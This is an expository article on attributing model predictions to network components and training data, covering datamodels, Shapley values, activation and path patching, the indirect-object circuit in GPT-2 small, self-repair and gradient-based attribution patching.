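# Attributing a model's predictions to its components and its training data

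## What it means to attribute a prediction

Attribution, in machine learning, means explaining one output of a trained model by scoring each of the things that produced it. Component attribution scores the parts of a neural network that together compute the output. Training data attribution scores the examples that shaped those parts during training. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a ferry as a bridge. A researcher could use component attribution to look for the parts of the network that caused the error, or training data attribution to look for the training photographs without which the network would have labeled the ferry correctly.

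An attribution score, whether for a component or a training example, is a claim about how the prediction would have differed without that component or example. Anyone with enough computing power can test the claim by removing the component, or retraining without the example, and checking how the prediction changes. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because the effect of removing one thing depends on what else is still there.

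### Networks and their parts

Everything a network computes depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training begins with random parameters. A program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that is large when the network's answers are bad. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The program uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training consists mostly of repeating this process many thousands of times.

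The network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A language model's possible answers are tokens, which are words and fragments of words, and its prediction is a set of logits for the next token.

Most current language models are transformers. For each token of its input, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how heavily to weight the tokens up to that point, then adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately, passing its numbers through two matrices with a simple nonlinear function in between. The values between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

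A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off or alter separately, and researchers can choose how finely to divide the model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, note that a transformer's components might be whole blocks of attention heads, single heads or single parameters. In their experiments, they divided a small image network into 2,306 convolution filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture) and a larger image transformer into 82,944 rows of its weight matrices.

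### Two ways of taking something away

Attribution explains a single number, the model output *f*. This can be the loss on one example. For classifiers, many researchers prefer the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) considered recording only whether the model was right, but decided against it because a yes-or-no output discards the model's confidence and works badly with the linear fits they planned to use.

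The counterfactual for components is the value of *f* after ablation, which means overwriting some components with zero, an average or another stand-in value and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Computing the counterfactual takes one forward pass, a single run of the input through the network.

For training examples, *f* has to cover the whole history of the model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write it as two functions in a row: a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into parameters, and a measurement that turns parameters into a number. Every parameter depends on every example, so nobody can delete an example's contribution from the finished network the way one can zero out a filter. Finding out what the model would have done without the example generally means training it again. To collect counterfactuals for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs,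 Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. At 17 seconds per network on one graphics processor, that comes to about two months of processor time, for networks tiny by present standards. (The same pool of networks did at least serve for every photograph whose prediction they wanted to explain.)

The two counterfactuals, retraining and ablation, differ most visibly in how much computation they need, but they also have different limitations. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most data attribution therefore describes how a training recipe behaves on average, and cannot show what an example did to a particular model. They fix all the random choices so that only the data can vary. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation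 is not really removal, because it pushes the network's internal values outside the range that training produced. Unlike a retrained network, an ablated one has had no chance to adapt to what is missing.

### The additive template

Number the parts 1 to *n*, whether they are components or training examples, and let *m* be a list of zeros and ones in which *mᵢ* = 1 means that part *i* stays and *mᵢ* = 0 means that it goes. Most attribution methods approximate the true output *f*(*m*) by

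*g*(*m*) = *b* + Σ *wᵢmᵢ*.

Here *b* is the intercept and *wᵢ* is the attribution score of part *i*. Ilyas, Park and colleagues fit this formula to training examples and call the result a datamodel. Shah and colleagues fit it to components with a method called COAR.

A positive score means that the part's presence raises the output, which helps the model reach the right answer if the output is a margin and hurts if it is a loss. The leave-one-out effect follows the same rule, as it is the output with every part present minus the output with one part removed. Papers differ on this convention. Shah and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for the leave-one-out baseline in their experiments, so the signs need checking before scores are compared across papers.

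The formula assumes that each part adds the same amount regardless of which other parts are present. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, observe that the vast majority of data attribution methods make this assumption, some explicitly and others through an approximation. Influence functions, which estimate an example's effect from derivatives at the end of training, belong to the second group. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, derived the exact error this assumption introduces when each training example is included independently with the same probability. The mean squared error of the best additive fit equals the combined size of all interactions among two or more examples.

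How large are those interactions in practice? For almost half of the 1,000 test examples that Saunshi and colleagues examined, they came to less than a tenth of the output's mean square. I would not lean on that figure too heavily, were it not for the company it keeps: -

Ilyas, Park and colleagues had already found that their additive fits predicted average outputs on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. That figure alone overstates how well the additive form fits, because the mean square includes the output's constant average, so an output that hardly varies will look additive whatever the interactions are. The fit was worst for examples near the boundary between two answers, which are the ones we would most like to explain.

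### Two redundant parts

Interactions between parts affect their scores. For example, suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one part is present and 0 if neither is.

Removing A alone leaves the output at 1 because B compensates, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 1 − 1 = 0. The effect of B is 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out therefore assigns no importance to either part, even though the output collapses when both are removed.

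The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Add the parts one at a time in a random order, record how much the output rises when part *i* arrives, and average over all orders. As a formula,

*φᵢ* = Σ [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)] / (*n* · C(*n*−1, |*S*|)),

where the sum runs over every set *S* of parts that leaves out *i*, and C(*n*−1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. In the example, whichever part arrives first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Each part comes first half of the time, so each Shapley value is 1/2.

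One can also fit the additive formula by least squares to all four subsets. The weight of A is then the average output with A minus the average output without it, or 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and B gets the same weight. The average output is 3/4, so the intercept is 1/4. The fit predicts 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25 for the intact model, a value the model never produces.

The table sets this case beside its mirror image, in which the output is 1 only if both parts are present.

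| Parts kept | Output if either suffices | Additive fit | Output if both are needed | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

The fitted weights and the Shapley values are 1/2 in both cases, so they do not distinguish two parts that duplicate each other from two parts that are useless apart. The leave-one-out effects are 0 for each duplicate and 1 for each part of the pair that must work together. In the second case, however, they add up to 2, although the total to divide is only 1.

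When parts interact, "the contribution of A" has no single meaning, and the right measure depends on its use. The leave-one-out effect is suited to checking whether it is safe to delete only A. Dividing a total among the parts requires scores that sum to it, such as Shapley values. The least-squares weights are suited to predicting the output for a random subset of parts. All of these measures agree when parts do not interact.

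Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, justified using the Shapley value for training data on grounds of fairness. A training example that never changes any model's performance should score zero, two interchangeable examples should score the same, and if the performance measure is a sum of several measures, an example's score should be the sum of its scores on each. Only the Shapley value meets all these conditions, up to a constant factor. In their tests on three datasets with mislabelled examples, inspecting examples from the lowest value upwards found the errors early, while leave-one-out scores did little better than random inspection for two of the three models. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the same formula to components, using ablation instead of retraining. Exact calculation requires the output for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles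 with each added part, so in practice both papers rely on random sampling.

Fairness conditions do not settle the matter, though. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) places leave-one-out effects and Shapley values in one family. Each averages the change that a part makes when it joins a set of other parts, but they weight set sizes differently. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest set. The Banzhaf value, also in the family, weights every set equally. According to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016), an unconstrained least-squares fit with equal weights also produces the Banzhaf values, whereas Shapley values come from a weighted fit that has to match the full total. Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide when there are two parts. With three redundant parts, each leave-one-out effect is 0, each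 Banzhaf value is 1/4 and each Shapley value is 1/3.

Diehl and Wilson's main complaint concerns *f*. Shapley values depend on how a model would perform if trained on only a handful of examples, and that performance is often undefined. A linear regression with 100 input variables, for example, has no unique solution on 80 records. The analyst must invent a rule for such cases, and different reasonable rules move credit from one example to another. Diehl and Wilson are mostly concerned with paying people for data, where a dishonest analyst could pick the rule that favours a friend, but an honest analyst also has to choose a rule. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reached a related conclusion about methods that score the features of an input: 26 of them differ only in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise the results.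 The same choices arise for components and training examples.

Whether training examples interact can depend on which output is measured. Saunshi and colleagues imagine a test photograph that a model gets right as long as more than half of a certain group of related training examples is present. Removing one example then does almost nothing, but removing most of the group flips the answer, so the effect of the group can far exceed the sum of the individual effects. If the probability of a correct answer instead rises along an S-shaped logistic curve with the share of the group present, the effects add up exactly when measured on the log-odds rather than the probability. This may partly explain why additive fits to margins work as well as they do.

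### Checking scores against the truth

Park and colleagues propose to judge a set of scores by treating them as predictions about models nobody has trained yet. They consider the popular method, looking at the top-ranked training examples, subjective and unreliable, because a training image can resemble the test image without having had much influence on it. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), works as follows for one example of interest.

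1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, such as half of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the example of interest.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the training examples in it. The sum is the predicted output.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs. It is 1 if the two lists put the subsets in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

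The LDS of a method is the average of these correlations over many test examples. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for their own method and 0.25 for earlier ones, on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the data removed.

Since only the order counts, the LDS doesn't depend on the intercept or scale of the scores, and a method isn't penalized for predicting 1.25 where the truth is 1. The size of the subsets matters much more. Removing 1% of the data tests how a model responds to small changes, while removing half tests how it responds to large ones, and a method can do well at one and poorly at the other. Random subsets also seldom expose redundancy. If the training set contains ten near-copies of a photograph and each subset keeps half of the data, all ten will be missing from roughly one subset in a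 thousand, so a test with 500 models will probably not include a subset that shows their joint effect.

For components, Shah and colleagues use a similar test. They ablate held-out random subsets of components, run the network, and correlate the true outputs with the predicted ones, again averaging over examples. They use the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, not just whether their order is right. Each check takes only one forward pass, so they can also vary the share of components they ablate and see whether scores fitted at one share still hold at another.

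### How far the parallel goes

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that attributing predictions to input features, training data and model components is one subject that separate communities have developed under separate names. They sort the methods by technique. Perturbation methods change something and measure the result, as leave-one-out retraining does for data and activation patching (copying a component's value from one run into another) does for components. Gradient methods estimate such effects without making each change. Linear methods, such as datamodels and COAR, fit the scores to the results of many random removals. Shapley values appear in all three fields. Zhang and colleagues see the empty cells in their table of techniques and fields as methods that might be useful to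 invent.

They concede that each field has its own aims and standards of comparison, and that some methods fit none of the three techniques. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn new components instead of scoring given ones. They also suggest that a single theory of function approximation might cover all of attribution, but this is still a hypothesis for data and components. The existing result concerns eight methods for input features.

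A cell may also be empty because the method doesn't suit it. Zhang and colleagues note that methods using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are common for training data and missing for components, and they recommend trying them there. But influence functions use the Hessian to estimate how all the parameters would readjust if an example lost its weight in training, and the parameters don't readjust after an ablation. A Hessian could still help describe how components interact, but that would be a different method with a similar formula.

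## Measuring a component's effect by ablation and patching

### Reading a contribution from the residual stream

A transformer's structure makes one kind of component score almost free. Every attention head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at the end of the network is a plain sum,

*r* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*,

where *cᵢ* is the output of component *i* at the last token, and the embedding that starts the stream counts as one of the components. To get the logit of a token *t*, the network divides *r* by a measure of its size, *σ*, and takes the dot product with a fixed vector *uₜ* that belongs to that token. A dot product with a sum can be split into its terms, so

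logit(*t*) = Σ (*cᵢ* · *uₜ*) / *σ*.

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. To explain why a model scored one word higher than another, they replace *uₜ* with the difference between the two words' vectors.

Dividing by *σ* is awkward because in many models *σ* is the root mean square of the entries of *r*, so it depends on all the components at once. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold *σ* at the value it took in the run they are explaining. The contributions then add up to the logit of that run, but they may not add up to the logit of a run in which a component is missing and *σ* has changed. McGrath and colleagues also subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability.

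Direct contributions leave out a component's effects through later layers. A head that detects which name occurred twice and passes this on to a head that picks the answer may contribute nothing directly. Components at earlier tokens always have a direct contribution of zero, since only attention can carry their results to the last token. Measuring these indirect effects requires an intervention.

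### Patching one activation

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer. They examined how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's output as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this kind, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

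Activation patching measures how much one attention head matters here.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the logit difference. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same grammar and length but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save the head's output. No name occurs twice in this prompt, so it has no single right answer.
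3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved one, and let all later layers compute from the altered stream.
4. Record the new logit difference. If it drops from 3.5 to 2.5, say, the head's effect on this prompt is 1.

Researchers average the result over many pairs of prompts. The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment measures, because patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. With the pair above, patching a head that only indicates that a name is needed would have no effect, since its output would be the same on both prompts.

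The steps above corrupt a working run, which tests whether the model needs the component. Patching can also start from the corrupted prompt, copy in one clean activation, and measure how much of the right answer comes back. This tests whether the component's clean output is enough. The two directions can give different results. When either of two parts is enough, as in the redundancy example earlier, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one to a corrupted run brings back the right answer. If the model needs both parts, corrupting either one is enough to lose the right answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

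Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate factual knowledge, is a restoring experiment. Take a prompt such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the name, which makes the model lose the answer "baseball". They then restore the clean activation at one layer and one token, leave the rest to compute from the noisy input, and measure how far the probability of "baseball" recovers. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where a restored activation is enough to bring the fact back. (Whether the map shows where to edit the fact is a separate question.)

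### Total effects, direct effects and paths

Patching a component and letting all later layers respond measures its total effect. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the effect of the same patch when every other component is held at its clean value. For a component in the residual stream, this is its direct contribution minus that of its replacement. If the replacement is zero, the direct effect equals the score from direct logit attribution. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its clean output but later components take the values they would have had after the ablation. Because logits are sums, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, apart from the change in *σ*.

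Path patching narrows the measurement further, to the influence of one head on a chosen set of receivers. Wang and colleagues do this with four forward passes.

1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and save all activations. This takes two passes.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. Save what arrives at the receivers.
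3. Run the clean prompt once more, insert only those saved inputs at the receivers, let everything after them compute normally, and record the logit difference.

Freezing the heads blocks every route that passes through another head. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so an effect that Wang and colleagues call direct can pass through an MLP and is not quite the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues define.

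An edge is a single path between two components. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's three kinds of input separately, compared with 156 heads and MLP layers. Testing edges one by one is slow, so many researchers use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the path from each head to the output and found that only a few heads near the end of the network had much effect. Three of them, the name mover heads, attend mainly to "Mary" from the last token and copy whatever name they attend to. In a check on individual names, the copied name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in a name mover's output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative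 name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

Next they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four. These S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) steer the name movers' attention away from "John". They depend on other heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while induction heads detect the same repetition using information that other heads copy from the previous token. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one.

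Wang and colleagues tested what information the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing the heads' outputs with those from several kinds of altered prompt. When the names were random but the positions unchanged, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the names stayed the same but the positions of the first "Mary" and "John" were swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The heads mostly pass on where the repeated name is, and to a lesser degree which name it is.

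The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and covers about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. With every other head ablated, it keeps 87% of the original logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built as a baseline has a gap of only 0.1, even though it leaves out several of the heads. Matching the model's output is therefore a weak test of whether a circuit contains everything the model uses.

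In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would make the two disagree, they found some with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. The account also takes the MLP layers as given. Most can be removed individually, but the model fails at the task if all of them after the first are removed at once.

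If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, but the task has remained a standard test case, and Khadka used it in 2026 to train an automated circuit finder.

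### What to put in a component's place

Ablation needs a value to replace a component's output. Wang and colleagues used the component's mean output over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies across those prompts. They chose the mean because replacing the output with zero gave noisy results. A likely reason for the noise is that later layers rely on the component's average output as a constant, which zero removes along with the information.

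The reference set matters as much as the decision to use a mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, because one name occurs twice in every original prompt and a mean over those prompts would have preserved that information. They also took a separate mean for each sentence template, since a given position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

Resampling replaces a component's output with its output on another input, so each replacement is a value that the component actually produces. However, the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and still saw large differences between replacements.

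Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the component's output on every input with the single constant that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses for different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. Li and Janson attribute the additional loss under zero, mean or resampled values to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement gives later layers misleading information as well as removing information. There is no formula for the best constant, so they search for it with gradient descent. In the benchmark *MIB* (2025), the search starts from the component's mean over the task data and runs for at most 1,000 steps, ending sooner if the loss on held-out data stops improving.

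Optimal ablation makes sense for measuring how much the task depends on the information a component carries. It is less suitable for predicting what would happen if the component failed, because a failure wouldn't replace the component's output with a constant tuned to limit the damage. The constant is also specific to one task and one loss, so a new task requires a new search.

These choices can change a study's conclusion, so a score is incomplete without its replacement value. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

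Shah and colleagues' warning that ablation does not really remove a component applies to all of these replacement values. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add that ablation may produce a combination of activations that no input could produce. This is true even of resampling. A head's output on a sentence about Alice may be ordinary, but it is now added to a residual stream otherwise computed from a sentence about Mary and John.

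Ablating a component can shrink the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The stream shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resampling. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation during an ablation, or patching paths instead of whole components.

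### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed to be the main source of the answer. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. The negative name movers also suppressed the name less, and one began to promote it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours networks with backup components.

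McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, ablated one layer at a time, and compared the direct contributions of all later layers before and after. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more when an earlier one was ablated. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with these responses together restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

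Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text, in several families of models. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then

self-repair = direct effect − leave-one-out effect = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

(They subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same amount.) The formula assumes that the replacement contributes almost nothing directly, which is usually true of an output resampled from unrelated text. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting the result of ablation. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

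Part of this is arithmetic. If ablation shrinks the stream, the network divides all the remaining contributions by a smaller number, and they grow. Write *σ* and *σ′* for the size of the stream before and after, *ℓ* for the original logit and *d* for the head's direct effect. With nothing else responding,

leave-one-out effect = (*σ*/*σ′*) · *d* − (*σ*/*σ′* − 1) · *ℓ*.

If *ℓ* = 15, *d* = 0.5 and the stream shrinks by about 2%, so that *σ*/*σ′* = 1.02, the leave-one-out effect is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21. This is less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda put the normalisation's share at around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat that figure as rough because it required capping extreme values.

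Erasure can also register as self-repair. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. But the early component's net contribution was already 0.3, so the leave-one-out effect is correct and nothing was repaired. A backup head, by contrast, does little in the normal run and compensates only after the ablation, so the leave-one-out effect understates the original head's contribution. The self-repair formula gives the same number in both cases. Telling them apart requires checking what the later components contributed before the ablation.

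Recent evidence suggests that erasure is routine in many current models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers write to the stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. The average cosine similarity between neighbours is about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. This happens in ordinary runs, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Patrawala and colleagues also rescaled one layer's output and measured how the next layer responded. Doubling the output strengthened the opposition, and removing it could make the next layer write in the missing layer's direction, much as in self-repair. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that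 never occur in normal use.

So a direct contribution measured at an early layer may be mostly gone one layer later. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, which matters because many well-known circuits come from GPT-2 small.

Self-repair does limited damage to circuit finding because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda argue that a head with a large effect will still stand out if self-repair hides much of that effect. Heads with borderline effects are easier to miss, and complete compensation can hide any head. The natural remedy is to ablate suspected backups together with the original head, but this requires knowing or searching for the right group.

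### Direct contribution against patching in reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) directly compares the two measures in reward models, which score responses to a prompt and which developers use to train language models towards answers that people prefer. A reward model is a transformer with a single output number, so each component has one direct contribution to the score. Nadaf computed these contributions for two 32-layer models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred response. Late MLP layers contributed most, and the last one was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every model and quality compared.

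Nadaf then took one pair for each quality, replaced the output of each of the 64 attention and MLP layers in turn with that layer's output on the dispreferred response, and measured the change in the score. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP layer (30.31), the second (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). On Skywork's correctness pair, however, attention layers nearer the middle of the network had the largest patching effects. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the direct contributions and the patching effects.

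| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the negative signs deserve little weight. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary Pearson correlation is +0.42, which shows how much a few extreme layers can change the result. The six correlations support only the weaker claim that a layer's direct contribution poorly predicts its patching effect.

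Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for a missing late layer. This cannot explain the last MLP's small patching effect, because no layer follows it to compensate. Apart from the normalisation, patching that MLP should change the score by the difference between what it writes on the two responses. The effect is more likely small because the MLP writes much the same on both. Direct contribution includes all of that output, while patching measures only the part that differs between the responses.

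The early layers are easier to understand. Patching one of them replaces its output at every token, so all later layers receive a mixture of activations from two texts. The early layers contribute little directly because their output is mostly input to later layers. McGrath and colleagues had found the same pattern in their language model, where early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, while the last layers had only direct effects.

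Direct contribution is the right measure for finding which layers write the final score, and patching is right for finding which differences between two inputs the score depends on. Patching also takes much longer. Nadaf reports about 10 seconds per pair for direct contributions and about 30 minutes for patching all 64 layers.

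## Approximating patching with gradients

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for every component and every pair of prompts. This is manageable for a few hundred heads and layers but not for finer divisions of a model. Patching each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than three million passes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, when each neuron at each token of a single 1,024-token prompt is treated as separate. Gradients can estimate all the patching effects at once, though some of the estimates are badly wrong.

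### The first-order estimate

Let *f*(*a*) be the model output as a function of one component's activation, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Patching replaces the clean activation *a* with the corrupted activation *a′*. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

*f*(*a′*) ≈ *f*(*a*) + (*a′* − *a*) · ∇*f*(*a*),

so the estimated change in the output is

(*a′* − *a*) · ∇*f*(*a*).

Neel Nanda introduced this estimate in 2022 under the name attribution patching. The estimate is negative when corrupting the component lowers the output, so its sign must be flipped before it is compared with a leave-one-out effect.

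The method is fast because one backward pass produces the gradient for every activation in the network.

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean output.
4. For each component, take the dot product of its activation difference and its gradient.

Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score every component on a pair of prompts, however many components there are.

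Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

(*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · ∇ᵥ*f*,

where *zᵤ* and *z′ᵤ* are the clean and corrupted outputs of *u*, and ∇ᵥ*f* is the gradient with respect to the input of *v*. A component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so one gradient at *v* serves every edge that leads into it. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) and 445 receiving inputs, and these few vectors are enough to score every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks the edges by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top *k* as the circuit.

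### Saturation

Attribution patching approximates the output by its tangent at the clean activation, so it is inaccurate when the output curves away from that tangent. Suppose a component's activation *x* is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is the sigmoid *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Patching changes the output from 0.953 to 0.5, a change of −0.453. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 3, with a slope of 0.0452, so attribution patching predicts a change of −3 × 0.0452 = −0.136, less than a third of the actual change.

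The estimate can also be too large. If the clean activation is 0 and the corrupted one is 3, the slope at the clean point is 0.25, so the estimate is +0.75, but the true change is +0.453.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score input features, replaces the single slope with an average over the whole path:

*f*(*a′*) − *f*(*a*) = (*a′* − *a*) · ∫₀¹ ∇*f*(*a* + *t*(*a′* − *a*)) d*t*.

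This equation is exact, and a few points approximate the integral well. In the example, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 average 0.1514, which gives an estimate of −0.454.

Following a separate path for each edge would bring back much of the cost that gradients were meant to save. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead blend the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the token embeddings *x* of the clean prompt with the embeddings *x′* of the corrupted prompt in *m* proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

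(*z′ᵤ* − *zᵤ*) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵥ*f*(*x′* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x′*)), with *k* = 1, …, *m*.

EAP-IG uses five blends, so scoring all edges takes about five times as long as with EAP. The blends include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one, which biases the average towards the clean end. On the sigmoid, the same five-point rule would give −0.390. Using more blends doesn't make EAP-IG converge on the true patching effect, because blending the prompts changes every activation together, whereas a patch changes only one.

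EAP-IG also works when the output is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which plain EAP fails completely. This divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it uses gradients at the blended prompts, which are not zero.

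In tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP, though circuits from real patching sometimes did better than both. Most of the straight path between inputs can still lie where gradients are close to zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses this by adapting the path to the model.

### An early accuracy check

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared estimated patching effects with true ones in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained little of the variation in the true effects (*R*² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

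The slope doesn't show that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, which is close to the slope, so the true and estimated effects must have almost the same spread. Scatter alone therefore explains the low slope.

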